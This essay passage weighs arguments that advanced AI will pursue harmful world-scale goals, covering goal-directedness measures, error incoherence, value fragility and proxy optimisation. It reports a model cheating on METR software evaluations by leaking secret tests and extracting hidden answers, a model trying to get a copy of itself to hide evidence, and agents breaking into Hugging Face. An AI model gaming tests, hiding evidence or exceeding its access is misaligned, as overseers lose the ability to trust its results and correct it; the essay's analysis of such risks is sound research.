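One common argument for expecting wide goals is that a useful AI system won't be open to exploitation. If an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, a trader can charge it a little for each swap and repeat the cycle forever. On this argument, a system that can't be exploited this way will act as though it maximised a utility function. Such a maximiser would have no rules that it refuses to break, would care about the long-term future, and would nearly always want more resources, since they would nearly always raise its expected utility a little.

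The last step does not follow, because a utility function can rank many things besides the state of the world. Suppose a trading program assigns a utility of 1 to doing what a profit-maximising trader would do when that is legal, and to making no trade when it isn't, and 0 to every other action. It maximises a utility function, but it never breaks the law to earn more. A utility function can also cover the agent's history, for example by ranking "never be the first to break an agreement" at the top. Gallow's "grand world" decisions, in which the outcomes include the agent's own acts, allow for preferences like these.

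Even a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that ranks twitching first. So knowing that a system maximises some utility function isn't enough to predict what it will do to the world.

When a program's goals concern its conduct, an observer knows more about its steps than about where it will end up, which is the reverse of the passenger's situation on the way to the airport. Someone who knows the trading program's rules can predict that it will make no illegal trades, but can't tell much from this about how much money it will end up with.

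Goals can also be limited in scope. A chess program that considers only legal moves plays far better than any human, yet it never distracts its opponent or tampers with the clock. Such programs are strong evidence that great ability in one domain doesn't require goals about the rest of the world. They are weaker evidence about systems built to run companies, because the useful actions in that work don't come from a short list.

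Putting a time limit on an agent's goal restricts its effects less than it seems to. Suppose an agent cares only whether all twenty switches are on at noon today. It has no reason to make plans for next year. But if it has already turned them on and sees a 1% chance that somebody will turn one off before noon, it would rather lock the door than leave it unlocked, and would prefer welding it shut to locking it. If its utility function doesn't count the damage, any reduction in the risk justifies the welding. The door will stay welded shut after noon, although the agent no longer cares. Telling the agent to accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success removes the reason to weld the door, but doesn't give it a reason to prefer plans that leave the door alone.

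People who expect dangerous maximisers can accept that AI systems could have limited goals but argue that few will. In their view, developers can train for results more easily than for good conduct, because results are easier to score. A trading firm knows its profit every evening, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Unconstrained systems may also outcompete constrained ones. They also expect people to give AI systems broader tasks as they come to trust them. Once AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors, rules that humans added may disappear or turn out to have loopholes.

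But companies also have commercial reasons to want AI agents that stay within bounds. If a company gives an agent with unlimited aims access to its accounts and servers, a malfunction could ruin the company. Developers could train an unconstrained agent first and then train a second one to imitate it except where it breaks a rule. This might roughly double the cost of training, which would be serious but not prohibitive. It would not help if the first agent were already too dangerous to run. Developers also lack a good way to check that an advanced agent really cares about a rule, since a deceptive agent would also behave well in a test.

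Decision theory therefore doesn't establish that advanced AI will have goals at the scale of the world. Whether it does will depend on how developers train their systems and what customers ask for. Researchers have begun to look for evidence in the systems themselves.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. The measure is how much better than random guessing we can predict that behavior by assuming the system has a goal.

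In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares. Cheese is equally likely to be to its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves towards it 80% of the time.

To score the mouse, we assign a utility of 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it, then work out how a mouse with this utility function would behave at each level of competence, from choosing at random to never missing. At each level, the predicted behaviour is as random as that level of success allows (hence "maximum entropy"), so the prediction includes no unwarranted assumptions. An 80% success rate predicts this mouse best. It gives the mouse's actual choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69.

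In bits, these scores are 0.28 and 1. The formula for information gain gives the same numbers when a target has a default probability of one half and the agent reaches it 80% or 100% of the time. Like information gain, the measure scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is equally predictable from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative in such cases.

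They tested the measure on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a goal in one corner, a cliff along one edge, and a wind that blows the agent off course 30% of the time. As they made the agent's choices more random, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to four while keeping the agent's choices optimal. The score also fell, because more ways of behaving would now succeed, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal.

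But the score stayed high when the computer searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest of the goal squares, so a function that rewarded only the squares it went to predicted its behaviour better than the true function did. An observer inferring the goal from the agent's behaviour would therefore have inferred one that was too narrow.

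According to a theorem in the paper, if an agent's decisions can affect next week only by affecting the state of the world tomorrow, then the agent is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. Someone who suspects a system of having distant aims could therefore look for evidence in the near future, provided they know which variables to watch.

Choosing those variables is the main difficulty. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very insightful. If the system is aiming at something nobody thought to measure, its score will be misleadingly low. The method also requires running many policies in the system's environment, which may take too much computation outside simple settings.

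Rajcic and Søgaard argue that these difficulties can't be overcome because goal-directedness isn't an objective property. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a setting with no cheese. Every route is then equally good, so a desperate search looks the same as wandering. They acknowledge that the measure gives a score of zero in this case, but object that zero is also the highest score available, which makes every behaviour equally goal-directed. This objection seems weak, because a score of zero only means that the behaviour provides no evidence. But the example does show that the measure can't detect a goal that the system has no power to affect, which could matter if the system acquires more power later.

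Their objection about detail is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any piece of cheese, or anything yellow, and it might want to eat it now or keep it for later. All these goals predict the same behaviour on the grid but different behaviour elsewhere. The simulation with the enlarged goal is a small example of this, because the narrower goal fitted the agent better than the real one.

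Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows how well a model fits a system but doesn't reveal a goal inside the system. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, since they started from Dennett and describe their measure as one of evidence. A good fit is enough for forecasting as long as conditions stay the same, but it isn't enough for predicting what a system would do with far more power than it had when it was measured, which is the situation the second premise is about.

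Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained a classifier to distinguish policies that were optimal for some reward from policies chosen at random. They used thousands of small artificial environments with ten states each. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in its current state. Policies the classifier rated as goal-directed did so less often and tended to keep more states within reach.

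They then trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, some with feedback on only one word fragment in each text and others with feedback on all of them, as a stand-in for the difference between rare and frequent rewards. Their classifier could identify which training a model had received from its internal activity, even when the models had trained on a different set of mathematics problems. This shows that the two kinds of training leave detectable traces, but sparse feedback on text is very different from the pursuit of distant goals.

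Rajcic and Søgaard tried a similar test. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then used a second program to identify each network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for anyone to identify it by inspecting the network. The result doesn't contradict Xu and Rivera's, because Rajcic and Søgaard used the networks' weights rather than their activity while running, and tried to identify which task a network had learned, not how goal-directed it was.

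### Consistent errors and random ones

When an AI system fails, it may be pursuing the wrong thing or merely making a mess. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by researchers in and around the AI company Anthropic, tried to measure how much of each there is. They ran the same model on the same task many times, usually at least thirty, and divided its error into two parts:

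error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

For example, suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same squared error, but its average answer is right, so the error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1. If a model answers 11 half the time and 15 the other half, bias contributes 9 and variance 4, so its error-incoherence is 4/13, or about 0.31.

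Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about what an AI system would do in safety-relevant situations. For each attempted repair, they recorded which automatic tests it passed and compared that result with passing all of them.

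In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Question difficulty might explain this pattern, since harder questions lead to longer reasoning. To check, the researchers split repeated answers to the same question at the median length. The longer answers were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate.

Model size had a less uniform effect. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones made fewer errors on all kinds of question. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size. Hägele and colleagues describe this last trend as noisy. They also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a minimum. As the networks grew, variance came to dominate their error.

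Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and that they are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. In the switches example, this finding concerns how an agent misses its target. A consistent agent misses in the same way each time, perhaps by always leaving the same switch off, so an observer who learns the pattern can predict its failures. If the failures are random, the observer can predict only how often they happen.

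We should be cautious about this evidence for several reasons. Error-incoherence is the random share of the error, so it can rise while total random error falls. The tasks also have right answers set by someone else, and a model that consistently picks the same wrong option on a science test isn't necessarily pursuing a goal. For open-ended safety questions, the researchers used a program that turns text into numbers to measure how much the wording of the answers varied, but differently worded answers can serve the same goal.

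Random errors are also easier to remove than consistent ones. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote among 101 runs will be right about 98% of the time. If the model has a consistent bias towards the wrong answer, voting makes it wrong more often. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers made the errors less incoherent, as did larger reasoning budgets. Voting doesn't help with irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, so random failures would remain a danger there. Where voting is possible, though, a developer who uses it will be left mostly with consistent errors.

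The models in the study are also weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and not all recent failures look random. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 took many steps that served a common purpose, although OpenAI had not given them that purpose.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by contrast, describes language models as having coherent value systems that emerge in training and go beyond repeating the biases of their data. It elicits a model's preferences among outcomes and computes utilities from them. Coherent preferences are consistent with one another, so a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Random answers would produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, so a low rate of cycles is evidence of some underlying order.

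The paper also examines whether models value uncertain prospects by their expected utility, whether they value some things as means to others, and whether they choose what they say they prefer. These questions are more relevant to the second premise than the ordering alone, because a model could rank every outcome consistently when asked and still do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Some of the order might also come from the human writing that models learn from, since the opinions people publish are far from random.

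The two papers are compatible, because a system could have stable preferences and still make random errors during a long task. Weak chess players, for example, all prefer winning to losing but blunder unpredictably. If AI systems are like this, their consistent preferences indicate where they would steer if they became more reliable, and their random errors indicate how far they are from being able to do so.

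### Which outcomes count as success

An agent's measured ability also depends on which outcomes the tester counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a model's ability as a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in a preliminary submission that revealed information about the secret tests for its final submission. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

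| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results, and excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly more capable at software and research tasks than the best existing systems.

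The first and last figures describe the same behaviour but differ by a factor of more than twenty because they correspond to different targets. One target contains only the outcomes in which the model solved the task as intended, while the other also contains those in which it got the score by breaking the rules. Any agent that ever cheats successfully will reach the larger target more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached it much more often. Someone who assumed that the model would either do the work as asked or fail could therefore forecast its behaviour on long tasks very poorly.

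The cheating also complicates the picture of AI failures as a mess. Exploiting a hidden test takes skill and serves a recognisable end, so it resembles bias more than variance. Hägele and colleagues say their results make research on this kind of behaviour, known as "reward hacking", relatively more important. But it isn't clear that GPT-5.6 Sol has a lasting goal of getting high scores. METR believes the prompts and exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

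METR was reassured that the model cheated fairly openly and that OpenAI had reported other incidents from its own use of the model, because this suggested that any more dangerous tendencies would probably have come to light too. In some of those incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models appear to cheat much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection.

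## How small the set of good futures is

Premise 3 is that good futures are a small fraction of possible futures. One version is easy to defend. If the atoms of the solar system were arranged at random, they would almost certainly form a thin gas with no people, music or conversation. Whatever people value has many parts arranged in particular ways, and atoms can be arranged in vastly more other ways.

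This version of the argument proves little. A random arrangement of matter would almost certainly contain no paperclips or torture chambers either, so by this count any definite kind of bad future is just as rare as a good one. Nobody expects the future to be a random arrangement, because people build houses and run hospitals, and an AI system with a goal would build whatever served that goal. The argument about AI has to count the futures that an agent might bring about, which are a very unusual selection from all the arrangements of matter.

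### A future with one part missing

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future shaped on purpose by some mind "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless that mind's goals have "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use to criticise and revise their morals. He would welcome a future that doesn't look human, such as a galaxy of strange beings who trade unimaginable goods and pursue aims that nobody alive today could understand.

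Yudkowsky argues by removing one part of human value at a time. A mind might care about nearly everything people care about but lack boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would replay a single excellent experience forever. Another mind might value the feelings people most enjoy, but not what those feelings are about, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. He also imagines a mind that makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, which leaves nobody to enjoy them, though he admits he doesn't know whether this is possible. He judges that each of these minds would produce a future with almost no worth, even though it is missing only a small part of human values.

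People value many different things, which is known as the complexity of value. Muehlhauser and Helm defend this claim with thought experiments from moral philosophy and findings from psychology and neuroeconomics. But complexity doesn't imply fragility. A library of ten thousand books takes a long time to describe, yet it is nearly the same library after losing one book, whereas a long password is useless with one wrong character. Evidence that people care about many things doesn't show whether value is more like the library or the password.

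Yudkowsky claims that several possible losses would each destroy nearly all value, but accepts that others would not. The philosopher Carlsmith reports an objection from Katja Grace of AI Impacts that examples such as losing boredom or consciousness are very specific ways for a mind to differ slightly from ours. Boredom and consciousness affect every moment of every life, so a mind that lacked either would change all of life. A mind that did not value gardening would do much less damage.

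Carlsmith adds that a decent number of people, including some of his friends, endorse the futures that Yudkowsky calls worthless. They would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with good experiences that have no contact with reality. Perhaps they would change their minds after more reflection, but if not, a future of their choosing is nearly worthless by Yudkowsky's standard too.

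Yudkowsky argues that even if boredom is useful, not every capable mind would have it, because a mind needs to explore only while exploring helps it find better options. After that, it does better by repeating the best one it has found. He thinks the human desire for steady novelty for its own sake is an accident of how people evolved.

### Wonderful futures that fall short

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how good the future would be if humanity survives but nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. On their scale, extinction has a value of 0 and a "best feasible" future, one as good as the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed forecast, has a value of 1. A "mostly-great" future has a value above 0.5, and a near-best future, or "eutopia", has a value above 0.9.

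The values in between come from comparing gambles. A future is worth 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. So anyone who values a pleasant future at less than 0.5 must judge a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction to be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that this is hard to believe of futures that seem wonderful. They add that someone could judge the gamble better and still think it wrong to take it on other people's behalf.

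Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. The two argue that this world could still miss most of the achievable value, in ways its inhabitants might never notice.

A future could fall far short of the best possible one simply by being too small. If every flourishing life adds to the value of the world, a civilisation that fills a galaxy could be worth billions of times more than one that stays around a single star, even though the people around that star would have no reason to complain. Another risk is how people treat minds that run on computers. Owning them like any other software may be a grave injustice, but if they get full voting rights, they could soon outnumber human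 voters, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values. A world of blissful beings without friendship or knowledge would be close to ideal if only experience matters, but nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves. Many such questions have no answer that is safe on every reasonable moral view.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also cite past societies that practised slavery and subjugated women, where often the wrong was not obvious even to the victims. Today, religious conservatives, environmentalists and socialists would each name a different severe flaw in the world. These examples are good evidence that a society can overlook severe flaws. They are weaker evidence about how many flaws a future society would have, because today's critics can't all be right.

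### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value may come from multiplying several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, which would explain how one flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future. A world of happy, free clones would score near zero on diversity, and so near zero overall.

In their model, each of *N* independent factors is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Minus the natural logarithm of such a factor follows an exponential distribution, as in the best-of-*n* calculation, and the product exceeds a threshold *x* when these logarithms add up to less than ln(1/*x*). The chance of this is

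1 − *x* [1 + *L* + *L*²/2! + … + *L*^(*N*−1)/(*N*−1)!], where *L* = ln(1/*x*).

With three factors, the chance that the product exceeds one half is 1 − ½(1 + 0.693 + 0.240), or about 3.3%. With five factors it is about 0.075%, and with ten about 4 in a billion. The chance that the *average* exceeds one half is 50% for any number of factors. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives the example of a future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the one low score brings the product down to 0.021.

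The model is an illustration, and its results depend on assuming that the factors are independent and multiply together. If the ten factors always rose and fell together, perhaps because wiser societies get more things right, the product would exceed one half whenever the common value exceeded 0.933. That would happen 6.7% of the time, compared with 4 times in a billion when the factors are independent. The factors' range also matters. If they are independent but each lies between 0.9 and 1, the product exceeds one half about 97% of the time.

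Moorhouse and MacAskill support their multiplicative model with an example. Someone who has good relationships, work and material comfort but suffers chronic pain or severe depression may be much closer in wellbeing to the median person than to the people whose lives go best. This is plausible, but it supports a weaker model than theirs. If wellbeing were a simple product and the pain or depression reduced one factor almost to zero, the life would be almost worthless, and few people would think a median life is that bad.

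The figure of 4 in a billion also uses a stricter standard than the essay, because it compares each future with a perfect score of 1, while Moorhouse and MacAskill compare it with the best feasible future. In the ten-factor model, the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, scores only about 0.11. A mostly-great future needs half that, about 0.055, and roughly 1 in 1,200 futures reach it. If we use the same forecast to find the best feasible future and to count the mostly-great ones, mostly-great futures can't be rarer than 1 in 10,000, which is 13.3 bits. They could be rarer in Moorhouse and MacAskill's own count, because it leaves out futures in which people try harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome.

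### Fussy and easygoing views

The product model assumes a formula for value, and Moorhouse and MacAskill also work through the kinds of formula a moral view might use. They call a view "fussy" if it implies that a mostly-great future is very unlikely, say below 1%, assuming humanity survives and people try no harder to do what is best than they do today. They call a view "easygoing" if it implies that such a future is likely under the same assumptions.

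A moral view is bounded if there is a limit to how good a world could be, and unbounded if there isn't. On the unbounded views they take most seriously, achievable value rises in proportion to the resources available.

| View of value | Verdict | What a mostly-great future requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded, in proportion to resources | Fussy | Nearly all reachable resources, put to almost exactly the best use |
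| Bounded for the universe as a whole | Fussy | The same, in practice |
| Low bound on humanity's contribution, with goods and bads added up separately | Fussy | Almost no bads anywhere |
| Low bound on humanity's contribution, with bads subtracted from goods first | Easygoing | A moderate surplus of goods |

On the unbounded view, size alone rules out most futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. They also expect the best uses of resources to produce far more value per unit than nearly all others, just as a few experiences in a life seem far better than the rest. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

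Even if the value of the whole universe has an upper bound, value still rises almost in proportion to resources over the range that humanity can affect, provided there are many other civilisations. In that case humanity can change the total only slightly, and a small piece of any smooth curve is nearly a straight line.

If goods and bads are valued separately, even a tiny proportion of bads can prevent a future from being mostly great. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star already achieves half of the greatest possible good, and that bads count as heavily as goods. If civilisation spreads to all 10²² stars within reach and one part in 10²² of what it creates is bad, those bads amount to one star's worth. That is enough to subtract half of the maximum, so the future is not mostly great, however good everything else is.

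Subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the bound avoids this problem. But then a future with a million galaxies of suffering, exactly offset by goods elsewhere, would be no better than extinction, and adding one happy solar system would make that future mostly great. If such a view sets no limit on how bad a future can be, it may also favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future would outweigh a large chance of a very good one.

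These defects are the best reason to doubt the easygoing view. Moorhouse and MacAskill also say it is a narrow slice of the possible views, but this is a weaker reason because the size of the slice depends on how one lists the views. Their survey leaves out views on which some futures can't be compared. MacAskill calls the assumption that all futures are comparable "very substantive".

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes another view on which great futures are easier to reach. On this view, someone might need only their own part of the world to go as they wish and the rest to contain nothing repugnant. He thinks such views are less tenable than they first appear, but "not totally doomed".

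Someone unsure which view is right might average them. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. With equal confidence in all three, the average is 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. But this assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on each view. On the methods of comparison that Moorhouse and MacAskill find most plausible, the difference is larger on the unbounded view, so the utopia's average falls.

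### Survival, decent lives and the near-best

The size of the target depends heavily on the threshold. These are the chances that the product of the factors reaches a given share of its maximum.

| Share of the maximum | 3 factors | 5 factors | 10 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 49% | 2% |
| 10% | 40% | 8% | 1 in 6,900 |
| 50% | 3.3% | 1 in 1,330 | 4 in a billion |
| 90% | 1 in 5,550 | 1 in 10 million | 4 in 10¹⁷ |

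A threshold of decent lives for everyone works differently, because it sets a minimum for each factor. If a decent life requires each of ten factors to be above 0.1, then 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of futures qualify. If the minimum is 0.3, only 2.8% do. Even a low minimum excludes many futures when there are enough separate ways to fall below it, but both of these shares are far larger than 4 in a billion.

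The model assumes survival, so it doesn't estimate how likely survival is. MacAskill puts the chance of avoiding extinction or permanent disempowerment this century above 80%, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of the best feasible value. On his estimates, a good future is therefore likely if "good" means survival, but unlikely if it means near-best.

His estimate of survival doesn't show how common survival is among the futures a misaligned AI would choose. People could live under a ruler with no sense of boredom if it left them air, food and a tolerable temperature. The fragility of value is therefore weak evidence that such an AI would cause extinction. Whether the AI would want the resources people live on matters more, and that is a question about instrumental convergence.

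If only near-best futures count as good, a future governed by decent people will probably fail too, and the premise no longer gives a reason to single out AI as a special danger. Carlsmith argues similarly against Yudkowsky that if value requires exactly the right goals, most people may be "paperclippers" relative to each other, meaning that each would find the others' ideal futures worthless. Carlsmith himself thinks that a great many people would create futures far better than one full of paperclips.

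*No Easy Eutopia* does not confirm *Value is Fragile*. Yudkowsky predicts that goals not inherited from humans would lead to a dull future whose loss nobody would mourn. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a future may be a small fraction as good as the best one, and Moorhouse stresses in the discussion thread that it could still be wildly better than the present. Its joy and freedom would be real. A common-sense utopia may be a failure on their scale, but it would refute Yudkowsky's prediction if it arose from goals not inherited from humans.

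### Sums, varieties and descriptions

Much of a future's value may be additive. If the ten factors were averaged, a future that was perfect in nine and scored zero in the tenth would keep 90% of its value, whereas if they were multiplied it would keep none. If half the value came from the average and half from the product, it would keep 45%. Value also seems to add up across places. On the unbounded views, each region contributes independently, so a flaw might ruin one region without ruining the others. A society that made ideal use of 30% of the reachable galaxies would get about 30% of the value if the rest were empty.

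Adding the factors instead of multiplying them does much less to make near-best futures common than it does for middling ones. The chance that the average of ten independent factors exceeds 0.9 is 1/10!, or about one in 3.6 million. High scores on nearly every factor are rare whether we add or multiply, so the choice between the two matters most for middling thresholds.

Good futures can be numerous and very different from one another and still be a small share of all possible futures, so their variety is not by itself an objection. Yudkowsky's galaxy of strange beings already allows for this variety. Suppose a hundred on-off switches describe the future, and it is good whenever the first twenty are on. About 10²⁴ settings are good, but they are only about one in a million of the total. Variety would make good futures common only if the different kinds together took up much of the outcome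 space. If each kind were as rare as a product of ten factors being above one half, it would take about 2.7 million non-overlapping kinds to fill 1% of that space.

The hardest objection is that the count depends on how we describe the outcomes. If we distinguish only "people flourish" from "people do not" and treat the two as equally likely, half of all futures are good, but if we count arrangements of atoms, almost none are. The product model has the same weakness. Dividing health into physical and mental health turns five factors into six, and the chance of a product above one half falls from 1 in 1,330 to about 1 in 11,700, though nothing about the future has changed. The division is justified only if the two parts vary independently and either alone can ruin the outcome.

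We could instead weigh futures by their probability rather than by counting descriptions. Dividing an outcome into parts would then make no difference, because the parts' probabilities add up to that of the whole. But if these probabilities already account for what a powerful AI would choose, "good futures are a small part" just means that good futures are unlikely, which is what the argument was supposed to show. Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid this circularity by using a default in which nobody tries harder than today to bring about the best outcome. Whether anyone will try harder, and how effectively, is then a separate question. For futures that an AI might choose, the corresponding default would be a distribution over the goals it might have if nobody had tried to give it good ones. As with the counts of random goals, the answer depends on which distribution we choose.

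## What a slightly wrong goal costs under strong optimisation

Premise 4 is that a strong optimiser with a slightly wrong goal will steer the world to a future below the threshold. The main reason to believe this is that any land, money or time used for something outside the goal could be used for the goal instead, so the optimiser has a reason to move it. For example, if inspectors judge a school only by its exam results, the school has a reason to replace music lessons with exam practice, even if all the teachers like music.

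### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this claim. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of these attributes and rises with each one it covers. Each attribute has a lower bound, and because resources are limited, raising one eventually means lowering another. The robot changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

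The paper's first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound. This holds even if the proxy covers 99 attributes out of 100. If an omitted attribute were above its bound, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy covers. That would increase the proxy, so the robot would not have settled.

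The size of the loss depends on how the attributes combine. Suppose a world has 100 units of resources to divide among four attributes. Each starts with 15 units, and 40 units lie idle. The robot's proxy scores three of the attributes just as people do but leaves out the fourth, so the robot ends up giving 33.3 units to each of the three and nothing to the fourth.

If value is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The robot's final division is then worth 17.3, up from 15.5 at the start, so the robot has made people better off. The best division, 25 units of each good, would be worth 20. If value is instead the product of the four amounts, as in the multiplicative model of good futures, the robot's final division is worth nothing.

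The theorem determines only the final state, but how the robot gets there matters too. Suppose the robot uses up the idle units before it takes from the fourth good.

| Units of each measured good | Units of the omitted good | Value as a sum of square roots | Value as a product (share of the best possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 15.5 | 13% |
| 28.3 | 15 | 19.8 | 87% |
| 30 | 10 | 19.6 | 69% |
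| 32 | 4 | 19.0 | 34% |
| 33 | 1 | 18.2 | 9% |
| 33.3 | 0 | 17.3 | 0% |

The proxy rises with each row. True value rises while there are idle units to use, then falls. If value is a product, the last step raises the proxy by about 3% and reduces true value to zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. As the system optimises this proxy, overall utility rises, levels off and then drops below where it started. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

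A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. It requires that, for any level of utility, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. (Formally, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach the level must form a closed and bounded, or compact, set.) The robot will then end up below any given level of utility, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

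In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the lower bound may prevent the harm. Suppose the value of a world is its happiness *x* plus its beauty *y*, where neither can be negative and limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* at or below 20. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss if the world began with 3 units of each, but a small gain if it began with 2 of each. The condition is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, and proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

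Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. Some omitted feature must be above its minimum today, and every feasible world with that feature at its minimum must be worse than today's. The first theorem then implies that fully optimising the proxy will leave the world worse than it was. For the four goods with square roots, the condition fails when the world begins with 15 units of each, since the robot improves it, but it would hold with more than 18.75 units of each. An incomplete goal is therefore more likely to do harm in a world that is already going well.

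In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase, which is harmful but not catastrophic. They measure how bad a loss is by comparing the result with two reference points. The "baseline value" is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The "orthogonal value" is that of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as one in which the world is always in a random state. The further the result falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value, the more the agent has undone what people had achieved or what already suited them.

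If value is a sum of square roots, the robot with the four goods does no damage on this scale, and it looks like a failure only when compared with the best possible division. If value is a product, the robot destroys all of it. Premise 4 therefore depends on whether more of the other goods can make up for the missing one.

### Ordinary options and extreme ones

A slightly wrong goal may do little harm if the agent pursues it weakly. Among pupils who study in the usual ways, exam marks are a good guide to understanding. But an agent that searched every possible way of raising marks would find stealing the exam paper, which raises marks more than studying does and teaches the pupils nothing.

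If a proxy is never wrong about an option's value by more than a small amount ε, strong optimisation is safe. The proxy overrates the option the agent picks by at most ε and underrates the best option by at most ε, so the pick is at most 2ε worse than the best. A large loss requires the proxy to be badly wrong about some options that the agent can reach. The proxy for the four goods is a good guide while the fourth good stays near 15 units, but a terrible one when the fourth good is close to zero.

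Carlsmith describes the general argument, known as "extremal Goodhart". It is named after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A slightly wrong utility function may correlate with the true one among the options people usually consider, but an extreme optimiser searches far more options, and the correlation may break down among them. If it does, an option's top score on the wrong function is no evidence of its true value, so we should expect the option to be worth no more than one chosen at random. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because it still doesn't explain when and why the correlation breaks down.

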